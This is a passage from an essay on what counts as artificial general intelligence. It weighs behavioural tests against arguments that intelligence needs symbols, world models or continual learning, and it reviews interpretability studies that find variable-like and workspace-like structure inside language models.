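The last ratio measures how strongly the pass supports general ability. If a generally able system would pass 90% of the time and a narrow one 10% of the time, the ratio is 9, and the pass is good evidence. If developers have tuned the narrow system until it passes 80% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and the pass is almost no evidence. Chen and colleagues say that no single test is definitive but that evidence accumulates. Evidence does accumulate, but ten passes are much stronger evidence than one only if a narrow system would be unlikely to pass all ten. If the same tuning helps with every test, the extra passes may add little.

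The remedy, as Burnell and colleagues propose, is to use private questions, test each faculty in several formats, and have an independent party audit both the tasks and the results. Salvaggio's objection holds against a system that has trained on the test, but it does not rule out every possible test. It is also much stronger for some tasks than for others. He allows that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. An expert can similarly check whether an olympiad proof is valid. There is no such check on consoling a lonely person, where the words may be perfect and Salvaggio would still say that nobody is present. He also argues that a model that passes the bar exam "behaves as if it knows the law", but that legal practice requires a concern for truth as well, which he does not see in the model's behaviour.

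Critics who want more than behaviour often say that an intelligent system needs a world model. Chen and colleagues treat this as another ability. In their account, a world model "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed", and an LLM can answer such questions. Block's table can answer them too, because its programmers have stored a sensible reply to every what-if question that a judge could type. Anyone who thinks the table still lacks a world model must mean a structure inside the system that produces the predictions, and a definition based only on abilities cannot require one.

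## Defining general intelligence by how a system works

People who think that Block's table lacks a world model want the definition of general intelligence to require something inside the machine. Others have asked for symbols, rules that work on any input, or the ability to keep learning. To clarify any of these requirements, we can ask whether a system would be generally intelligent if it could do everything a person can do but lacked the required mechanism.

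Someone who answers "no", like Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's "prescriptive" critic, is making a claim about what "general intelligence" means. Test results can't refute it, though other people may not find the definition useful. Someone who answers "yes", like their "empirical" critic, is predicting that systems without the mechanism will fall short. Results can refute this prediction, but only if people can check for the mechanism without relying on how well the system performs. Otherwise, the critic can say that any system that succeeds must have the mechanism.

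### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, treated the need for symbols as a discovery about nature. They defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure, called an expression. A physical symbol system contains expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. An expression "designates" an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. The system can "interpret" an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. On an ordinary computer, a file name designates a file because programs can use the name to open the file, and the computer interprets a program's name when it runs the program.

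Newell and Simon also required that a symbol can designate any expression, that the machine has expressions for all its own processes, and that it can create and change expressions freely. Expressions must last until something changes them, and their number must be practically unlimited. A thermostat doesn't qualify, since its reading only stands for the temperature. General-purpose computers come very close to meeting these requirements.

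Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They called these systems necessary because they expected analysis to show that every generally intelligent system is one. They called them sufficient because they thought any large enough physical symbol system could show general intelligence with the right further organisation.

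Newell and Simon defined general intelligent action by behaviour. In any real situation, the system acts in ways that suit its own goals and the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. A system without symbols that did everything a person can do would therefore count as generally intelligent, and it would disprove their hypothesis that general intelligence requires a physical symbol system. They accepted that the hypothesis "could indeed be false".

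It is hard to say what result would refute the claim that symbols are necessary. An LLM runs on a general-purpose computer, but if that were enough, every computer program would satisfy the hypothesis. Newell and Simon called it "a specific architectural assertion", so the symbols have to be part of how the program itself works. A transformer's activations, which are long lists of numbers, don't obviously qualify. A product in which an LLM writes a program, edits it and runs it comes much closer, because the program is a lasting expression that designates a process, and the product carries that process out. If a product like this were generally intelligent, Newell and Simon could count it as a success for their hypothesis. A network that was generally intelligent without writing and running programs would be a better test, but researchers would still have to establish that it contained no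 symbolic processes of its own.

Newell and Simon compare their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which is valuable even though many diseases have other causes. The comparison suits the weaker claim that symbols are a good place to look for intelligence, but a single exception would disprove a claim about *any* generally intelligent system.

The claim that symbols are sufficient is even harder to refute, because a failed program may only show that its programmers hadn't found the right way to organise them. But the record of hand-written knowledge is discouraging. In 1984 Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical statements such as "a daughter is a child" and "people love their children". Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that Cyc now holds more than 25 million of these statements and has contributed to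 a variety of AI projects. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, still thinks that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea", because so many of the rules have exceptions, such as people who don't love their children.

Symbolic programs also have to search through possible solutions, which can multiply very fast. A salesman who visits *n* cities and returns home has (*n* − 1)!/2 possible routes. That is 181,440 routes for 10 cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20. In the published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun says that Newell and Simon didn't realise this when they wrote the General Problem Solver. They knew it by 1976, and one of the two subjects of their lecture was heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to examine only the promising options. But a symbol system could be sufficient for intelligence in principle and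 still be far too slow to be useful.

### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

The best-known argument that minds need structured symbols is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that connectionist theories, which model the mind as a neural network, couldn't explain it.

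A symbolic system might store the thought that John loves Mary as LOVES(JOHN, MARY), with one position for the lover and another for the person loved. Swapping the names gives LOVES(MARY, JOHN), which uses the same symbols, so a system that can build either expression can build the other.

Now suppose that a network represents the same thought as a set of features: {John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient}. The agent is the one who loves and the patient is the one who is loved. "Mary loves John" needs two other features, Mary-as-agent and John-as-patient, and nothing about the set guarantees that the network has them. There is a further problem when the network has to represent two facts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" becomes

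{John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates, Sally-as-patient}

but "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" becomes exactly the same set. The features don't record who loves whom.

The network could have a separate feature for each complete fact, such as John-as-agent-of-loving-Mary. This removes the ambiguity, but with 1,000 people and 100 verbs, the network would need 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 million, features. A symbolic system can represent the same facts with 1,100 symbols and a rule for combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that even the enlarged network couldn't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

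They make a similar point about reasoning. From "John went to the store and Mary went to the store", a symbolic system can infer "Mary went to the store" because any sentence of the form "A and B" implies B. The rule depends only on the form, so it works for sentences the system has never processed. A connectionist network learns to go from "A and B" to B because the two have often occurred together in its training.

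The whole argument is roughly:

1. Human thought is systematic.
2. Structured symbols explain why, because related thoughts contain the same parts in different positions.
3. A network without structured symbols could have one thought and lack the other, so its architecture doesn't explain systematicity.
4. Therefore, the mind works with structured symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that a network could implement a symbolic system, much as electronic circuits do in a computer. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin describes this as a dilemma for connectionists. If their theory can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate, and if it does so by implementing a language of thought (an inner language with its own grammar), it isn't an alternative to the symbolic theory.

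Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain human thought, so they didn't need to decide whether an unstructured machine that could do everything a person does would be intelligent. Applied to AGI, their argument makes most sense as a prediction that a network without structured symbols won't be reliably systematic. But if a network turns out to be systematic, they can say that it must be implementing a symbolic system, and the network's behaviour alone can't show whether that is true.

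In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested people and a network on the same invented language, in which words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "dax fep" three red ones, someone who works out that "fep" means "three times" can answer "wif fep" without having seen it before. The 25 participants studied 14 examples and then answered 10 new instructions.

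The network was a standard transformer with no added symbolic parts. Lake and Baroni trained it on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, a few worked examples and a new instruction to carry out. Because the meanings of the words kept changing, the network had to infer them from the examples rather than memorise them. They also included human-like mistakes in the training, at about the rate people made them. They froze the weights before the test.

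| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the grammar exactly | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, for answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that treated every word as a single circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The network's figures come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with answers sampled in proportion to the probabilities it gave them. When Lake and Baroni took its most probable answer each time, it got every instruction right. The same approach brought error rates below 1% on parts of two existing benchmarks. One benchmark, SCAN, includes a single training example of "jump" and then tests combinations such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

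Lake and Baroni's results show that a neural network can behave as systematically as a person on a task of this kind. They only partly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted the architecture to explain why thought is systematic. Lake and Baroni scored models on how well they predicted people's answers, with scores closer to zero being better. Their transformer scored −358, about the same as a symbolic model that was given the grammar and human-like biases (−357). A transformer without the training on changing grammars scored −1,265. The same type of network can therefore be systematic or not, depending on its training, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect if the architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity.

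A defender of networks could reply that people's systematicity may also come partly from experience, and that the people in the experiment got almost a fifth of the answers wrong. Lake and Baroni don't settle the role of experience, because they modelled adults' skills and not how adults acquire them.

The tests were also narrow. The benchmark tasks put new words into familiar sentence patterns but did not test new patterns. Succeeding on an invented language of coloured circles requires far less ability than doing everything a person can.

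### Marcus's case for explicit symbolic operations

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, is more concerned with whether systems work reliably than with how to explain human thought. A rule such as "to double a number, add it to itself" contains a variable, so it works for any number, including one that nobody has tried. A network learns from examples and may fail on inputs that don't resemble them. His case comes down to this:

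1. A generally intelligent system has to apply abstract ideas reliably in unfamiliar situations.
2. Neural networks on their own become unreliable when a situation differs too much from their training data.
3. Explicit operations on symbols work in every case that fits the rule.
4. Therefore, a generally intelligent system needs explicit symbolic operations, probably combined with neural networks.

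R&D World quotes an October 2025 lecture at the Royal Society in which Marcus mentioned models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant and produced five hands when asked for three. He said he had described the same weakness in 1998. He also argued that the mind has different parts that work in different ways, whereas LLMs rely on one method, sequence prediction, for everything.

There is some good evidence that adding symbolic methods to neural networks helps. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, built a system in which a neural network recognises objects in a picture and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Scientific American reports her estimate that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with 7,000. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves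 olympiad geometry problems, also combines a neural network with symbolic methods.

This shows that symbols can be useful, but Marcus concludes that they are necessary. That conclusion follows only if nothing else can make a network reliable, and Lake and Baroni made theirs reliable on new combinations by changing its training.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has the best-known objection. In his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson", he argued that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods using more computing power have repeatedly outperformed those systems. Scientific American quotes his more recent view that adding a more manually crafted, symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Marcus often points out that Sutton has since praised Marcus's criticism of LLMs, but Sutton can agree that LLMs have serious limits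 without agreeing that symbols are the remedy.

Both sides can also claim some of the same successes. Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a search through a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Sutton's general methods are "search and learning", so he can claim Stockfish too. Its success does little to decide between Sutton and Marcus unless they agree on whether tree search counts as a symbolic method or a general one.

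LeCun has raised a different problem, that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. One likely reason is that a network learns through many small adjustments, whereas a statement in ordinary logic is either true or false. Logic tensor networks deal with this by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

Marcus supports his view of what general intelligence needs with examples of failure, so it is reasonable to read it as a prediction that no network without symbolic operations will do everything a person can do. How well the prediction has held up by 2026 depends partly on what people count as an LLM. Some systems have an LLM answer a question by writing a Python program and running it. Marcus could call such a system neurosymbolic and an enthusiast for scaling could call it an LLM with a tool, so both can say they were right when it succeeds.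 To test the prediction fairly, they would have to agree beforehand whether the network is allowed to run code.

The examples from Marcus's lecture have the opposite weakness. They are specific enough to check, but they concern models from 2025 and earlier, and a later model that labels the elephant correctly would refute only the example. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agrees with Marcus that models are uneven. In 2026 he described current models as "very jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks but weak at some very basic ones. Brockman expects the weakest abilities to improve within a couple of years until they cover almost any intellectual task on a computer, while Marcus has heard the same promise for a quarter of a century. The gold-medal olympiad results that Chen and colleagues cite challenge the view that LLMs can't reason through long, exact arguments. They challenge Marcus's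 view less strongly, because olympiad problems are new but belong to a familiar type.

### LeCun on text and the physical world

LeCun agrees with Marcus that scaling LLMs won't be enough, but he doesn't want to add symbols. He thinks the trouble is what LLMs learn to predict. His case, as he explains it in LeCun and Manyika's conversation, has four steps:

1. An intelligent system has to predict what will happen in the world, including the results of its own actions, and use those predictions to plan.
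2. Observations of the physical world contain a great deal of detail that nobody can predict.
3. Training a system to predict every detail works for text but not for video or other sensory data.
4. Therefore, the system has to learn an abstract representation that leaves out the unpredictable details, and make its predictions there.

LeCun supports the third step by pointing out that the number of words is limited. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can give each of them a probability. But a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ forms, or roughly 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰, which is too many for any model to list a probability for each.

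The size of this number proves less than it seems to, because there are also 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and an LLM handles them by predicting one token at a time. A model could predict an image in small pieces in the same way, though LeCun says this has been tried and "it doesn't work that well". His stronger argument is that a model that has to predict every detail uses most of its capacity on noise it can't predict, such as the movement of each leaf when a camera films a tree on a windy day. He contrasts this with the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position and speed of every molecule.

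His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the design behind V-JEPA 2. An encoder *E* turns an observation *x* into a shorter abstract description, *E(x)*. A predictor *P* then uses this to predict the description of a later or hidden observation *y*. In its simplest form, training tries to reduce the error

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

JEPA compares a predicted description of *y* with the encoder's description of *y*, so the encoder can leave out details that the predictor cannot predict. A generative model would compare its prediction with *y* itself, down to the individual pixels.

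This creates a new problem, which LeCun calls collapse. If the encoder gives the same description, say a row of zeros, for every input, the predictor can always predict zeros, and the error is zero even though the system has learned nothing. Training therefore has to keep as much information in the description as possible while still making it predictable.

Planning also takes a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state *sₜ* and a possible action *aₜ*:

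sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

LeCun says a pure LLM doesn't use such a model to search for a good plan. It produces one token after another without comparing complete answers. He accepts that some systems generate many answers and use a second network to choose among them, but he calls these "no longer pure LLMs" and their search "very primitive".

LeCun would presumably accept a machine that lacked JEPA but did everything a person can. He is sure that machines will one day match people in every domain, and he argues against LLMs by listing things he expects they won't be able to do. (He objects to the word "general" because he thinks human intelligence is specialised too.) His claim is therefore a prediction, and one of its two parts has held up better than the other.

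The part about the physical world is still plausible. Transformer notes that LLMs have been trained on a vast amount of writing about driving and still can't drive a car. Learning from text may be the problem, because people rarely write down what everybody already knows. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of the field from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes this argument in its chapter on robots and other systems with bodies. The chapter adds that passively watching video doesn't teach a system how to act either, so LeCun can't rely on video alone. It also describes having a body as sufficient but not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

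The part about planning looks weaker. Transformer finds current LLMs "shockingly capable" of doing many long, complicated tasks without supervision, though often unreliable on tasks with many steps. LeCun could say that these systems succeed because developers have added search, but then he would no longer be predicting that systems built around LLMs will fail.

The evidence for LeCun's alternative is also thin so far. The V-JEPA 2 robot's success with unfamiliar objects is impressive but narrow, and generative world models, which do produce detailed images, already help to train self-driving cars. LeCun admits that he didn't expect prediction to work so well for text, and that learning from video turned out to be much harder. He could still be right about the next step, but this is a reason to be cautious about anyone's predictions of what a training method can't achieve, including his.

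### Wang's adaptation and Bennett's artificial scientist

Pei Wang, who built the reasoning system NARS, defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He reasons that any real system has limited memory and computing power, has to respond in time, and may meet tasks that nobody prepared it for. No method can guarantee the right answer under these conditions, so the system has to adapt by using its past experience and revising its beliefs as it goes.

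Wang's claim about what "intelligence" means implies that a system that did everything a person can do, but never adapted, would not be intelligent. Block's table has all the knowledge it needs and never learns anything, so it isn't intelligent in Wang's sense, however good its replies are.

In practice, though, the answer matters less than it seems to. People can start an unfamiliar job and be good at it six months later. A machine of realistic size that couldn't learn would fail at this, so it couldn't do everything a person can. Wang and someone who defines intelligence by ability would disagree about Block's table, but they might well agree about every machine that anyone could build.

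Michael Timothy Bennett's *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) follows Wang in treating intelligence as adaptation, and describes an AGI as an "artificial scientist". Besides answering questions, a scientist decides which experiments are worth doing, works out what causes what, and changes her mind when a result surprises her. Bennett doesn't tie this definition to one architecture. He expects AGI to combine several methods, and thinks the main obstacles now are how much data and energy systems need.

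LeCun describes the same behaviour in babies. At about eight months, they repeatedly throw toys off a high chair and watch them fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule they have just learned. He would like machines to similarly notice when they can't predict the result of an action, and then try the action.

Driving illustrates Bennett's concern about data. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. A writer in Transformer got a Florida driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice. The difference is enormous, although the comparison is a little unfair because a teenager has already spent many years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do.

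"Artificial scientist" is a demanding standard, because most people aren't scientists. Bennett could reply that everyone, including the babies, does some of what a scientist does, but then he has to say how much is enough. Brockman described a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time, gave it to OpenAI's model and got a solution 12 hours later. If the account is accurate, the model did part of a scientist's work. But the physicist chose the problem, and Bennett's definition covers choosing problems as well as solving them.

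The usual objection to counting LLMs as intelligent under Wang's definition is that they stop learning once developers release them, because their weights stay fixed. In 2025, the AAAI report made the same criticism of AI systems in general. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report found that current systems can't learn continuously and lack people's structured memory for past events.

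A network with fixed weights can still learn. After Lake and Baroni froze their network's weights, it worked out the meanings of new words from examples. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network uses the information in its current input. They distinguish it from in-weight learning, which changes the network's weights. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes another network that learned in context to handle combinations of colours and animals that weren't among its examples.

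In-context learning normally lasts only as long as the conversation. Similarly, a person with severe amnesia may follow an argument, or learn a game and play it well, then remember none of it the next day. Most people would still call that person intelligent, so lasting memory can't be essential to intelligence in the ordinary sense. It is much more plausibly required for doing everything a healthy adult can do, such as that unfamiliar job.

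Software around an LLM can also save notes and put them back into later conversations, so the product changes with experience even though the network doesn't. Wang's definition applies to an "information-processing system" but doesn't specify whether that means the network or the whole product. Researchers could avoid some of this argument by giving a product a real job for several months and checking whether it makes fewer mistakes at the end than at the start. They would also have to make sure nobody replaced the model with a better one during that time.

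### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Journalists often cite the AAAI report's survey of 475 people as evidence that LLMs won't lead to AGI. About two thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They chose which themes to answer questions on, so the results for a given question don't necessarily describe all 475.

In the report, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes this as a result about scaling up large language models, but the report's wording covers every current approach. Someone could have answered "unlikely" because they agreed with Marcus, LeCun or Wang, or because they expected AGI to come from an idea nobody has had yet.

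In a separate question, respondents estimated "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning", as AAAI words it. Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more. The other 38.2% put it at 25% or less. Only slightly over 55% of the respondents, about 260 people, chose to answer questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% comes to around 160 people. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. If an LLM passes one calculation to a symbolic program and the answer depends on it, the symbolic share could count as tiny or decisive. The question also covered only human-level reasoning, which is just part of what most people mean by AGI.

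Both results reflect opinions from early 2025 or before. The respondents hadn't seen GPT-5 or the models that Chen and colleagues assessed in 2026, and some respondents may answer differently now.

The same survey asked what a process needs to count as reasoning. Only 23.7% chose the use of a formal system and solver, 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness, and 77.5% chose the ability to incorporate knowledge. Most respondents expected human-level reasoning to depend heavily on symbolic techniques, but few considered formal methods part of what "reasoning" means.

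## Whether language models and symbolic systems are separate kinds

When the AAAI survey asked what percentage of a human-level reasoner would have to be symbolic, it didn't define "symbolic". People who ask whether AGI will be an LLM or a symbolic system have the same problem, and they also assume that a machine can't be both. At least three criteria are in use:

1. The system stores explicit expressions, such as LOVES(JOHN, MARY), whose parts software can pick out, copy and rearrange.
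2. The system applies rules to those expressions, and the rules depend on an expression's form, whatever it is about.
3. People wrote the rules.

A system can easily meet some of the three criteria without meeting the others. An address book on a phone stores expressions but draws no conclusions from them. Software that works out if-then rules from hospital records stores expressions and applies rules to them, but no person wrote the rules about patients. A thermostat follows a rule that an engineer wrote, but it has no expressions to apply it to. The General Problem Solver and Cyc meet all three criteria, so anyone thinking of programs like these has little reason to separate them.

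LLMs are hard to classify because it is unclear what counts as "explicit". The text of a conversation is explicit, but the network itself contains only long lists of numbers. These numbers could encode the same structure as an expression, even if nobody could point to the part that means "Mary". Researchers have started to look for such structure and test whether networks use it.

### Variables inside a network

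Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how the openly available model Llama3-70B completes simple patterns. Under the rule ABA, a prompt might contain "lamp tree lamp", "fish door fish" and then "chair cloud", which the model has to complete with "chair". Under the other rule, ABB, the examples would be "lamp tree tree" and "fish door door", and the answer would be "cloud". Yang and colleagues picked the words at random, so knowing which words usually go together didn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

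Researchers traced the answer to three kinds of attention head. An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current position.

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third word of each example with the first two. The second "lamp" matches the first word, so these heads represent it as the variable A. In "lamp tree tree" they would represent the last word as B.
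2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the variables in the finished examples to predict the next variable in the unfinished one.
3. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that this variable stands for in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

The last step resembles what a computer program does when it looks up the value of a variable.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues ran the model on two prompts and copied a head's output from one run into the other. They used pairs such as "lamp tree lamp" and "tree lamp lamp", which end in the same word but give it different roles. If a head carries only the word "lamp", the copy should make no difference. If it carries the variable, the model should switch to the other rule. Let *y* be the right answer to the original prompt and *y\** the answer under the other rule, and let *f* and *f\** be the model's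 scores for an answer before and after the copy. The effect is

s = [f\*(y\*) − f\*(y)] − [f(y\*) − f(y)]

If *y* was ahead by 5 before the copy and *y\** is ahead by 3 afterwards, *s* is 3 − (−5) = 8. A fairly small set of heads had large effects, and they were in the layers that the account predicted. Yang and colleagues then switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost all of them to lower the probability as much.

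This is good evidence that the model uses something like variables on this task. But the variables are only approximately abstract, because the first two kinds of head also preserved some information about the particular words. The copying tests covered one model, a very simple task and 20 prompts that the model had already answered correctly. Although Llama3-70B needs these heads to complete the patterns, another system might complete them without variables.

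Yang and colleagues wondered how much the mechanism owed to the design of the transformer. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that it owed surprisingly little. They trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of pattern. For each trained network, they averaged its activity at the third word over many ABA examples to get a vector *e*_A, and did the same with ABB examples to get *e*_B. They then changed the activity *z* on a new ABA example to

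z − e_A + e_B

and recorded the "flip rate", which is how often the network switched to the other rule's answer.

The flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. It was also 98% when any token could be an A or a B, but almost zero when every token had only ever appeared in one role. Networks trained with fixed roles still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, apparently because they had learned which tokens were As and which were Bs and didn't need the rule. With a vocabulary of 100, these networks failed once Li and Webb reversed the roles.

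A plain multilayer perceptron, a much simpler network with no attention heads, produced the most surprising result. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to master the task. So we can't tell whether a network uses variables from the fact that it is a transformer or from a high score on familiar questions. Li and Webb only partly reproduced what Yang and colleagues had found, because their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but applied the rule in a different way. Nobody knows yet how the perceptron applies the rule.

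### How numbers can record who chases whom

A variable is less than an expression. Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about networks was that a set of active features doesn't record who loves whom, and adding up a vector for each word has the same fault, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" give the same sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks avoid it by combining each word with its role. They used a formula that Paul Smolensky, one of the team, proposed in the 1980s:

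E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here *fᵢ* is the vector for a word and *rᵢ* is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid. *W* stretches the total and *b* shifts it, without losing the arrangement.

A tiny example shows why this works. Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

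| | Grid, first row | Grid, second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The grids differ, so they preserve the order. The method needs one vector for each word and one for each role, rather than a separate feature for every combination.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of many networks, including seven LLMs, then replaced the real vectors with the formula's output. The networks' behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit the vectors to change how a network interpreted a sentence. After a network read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from one role to the other, and the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In GPT-OSS, an openly available OpenAI model, such edits worked about 90% of the time on average.

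They conclude that networks come close to being symbol systems without exactly becoming them, a position they call limitivism. It lies between the view that the success of networks makes symbols unnecessary and Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a successful network must be implementing a symbol system. The failed edits fit this conclusion, though some may have failed only because the researchers had to guess the roles in advance and guessed wrong. The method shows how a network arranges information but not how later layers use that arrangement. It therefore provides evidence for implicit expressions, whereas Yang and colleagues' head-by-head tests provide more evidence about rules.

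### A workspace made of words

Some psychologists and neuroscientists think the brain has a "global workspace". On this theory, many specialised processes run separately, and a person can report a piece of information and reason with it once it enters a space that the processes share. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of deliberately planning where to go shopping, and contrasts this with keeping one's posture, which people do without noticing.

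Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the network's activity that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activity that these directions describe the "J-space".

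When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the direction that represents it is active in the model's middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped this direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that depended on a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 internally went through 21, then 42, then 49 before it produced any output.

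The J-space has three structural signs of a workspace:

- It carries meaningful content only in the middle layers, from a bit over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output.
- It is small. About 25 directions are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the network's activity.
- Its content spreads widely. The next layer can amplify these directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, and certain attention heads pass them on to later positions.

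It also seems to be involved in only some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found everything the theory describes. They found no clearly separate specialised processes, and information spreads during one pass through the network, without the brain's feedback loops. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it probably misses some of what the model is working with.

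The most relevant evidence of symbols comes from an experiment that replaced "France" with "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents. If one swap changes all the answers correctly, "France" is acting like a value that many different operations can take as input. The swap worked in this example, but across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, it succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the J-space contains expressions, because at one position it amounts to a weighted list of words that doesn't show who did what to whom. The network may well represent that elsewhere.

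### Astra's notes and programs

Some models also write symbols down, where anyone can read them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

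One note from a game called s5i5 reads:

`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

The 8 and the 10 are the colours of two mechanisms in the game, and the line is a plan for changing the mechanisms in order. The numbers after "to" are probably target lengths, since another note from the same moment lists lengths. So the plan seems to be to extend the colour-8 mechanism to length 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to length 2, and then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to length 1. ARC Prize doesn't explain whether "retract" and "shorten" are different operations. A later note, which includes `rotate=(49,18)`, lists the screen coordinates of the controls for such operations.

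The notes clearly meet the first criterion. It is less clear that they meet the second, because no separate program carries out the plan. The network that wrote it also reads it and chooses the next move, and could depart from it. Researchers could check by changing "to2" to "to3" and seeing whether the moves change, but ARC Prize doesn't report such an experiment.

The notes might even be a by-product. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) proposes that symbols are mainly tools for communication, including an agent's communication with itself, and that the real thinking happens in patterns of neural activity that the symbols merely describe. Astra's notes fit the first half of this proposal well, since they carry information from one request to the next. They probably leave something out, because Astra did much better when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning.

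But there is some evidence that the steps a language model writes out are part of its thinking, and not only a description of it. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Claude's scores on school maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer straight away. They think the written steps replaced what the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

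In another setup, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code, and it wrote tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search for moves and make plans. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with `maze_solver.py`, then added `combat_solver.py` and `patrol_solver.py`, and used `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with what happened. It is doubtful whether the notes meet the second criterion, but these programs do, because a computer executes them exactly as written.

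### Four hard cases

We can apply the criteria to four systems that are hard to classify as either LLMs or symbolic systems. One involves Lean, a programming language in which people or machines write mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step.

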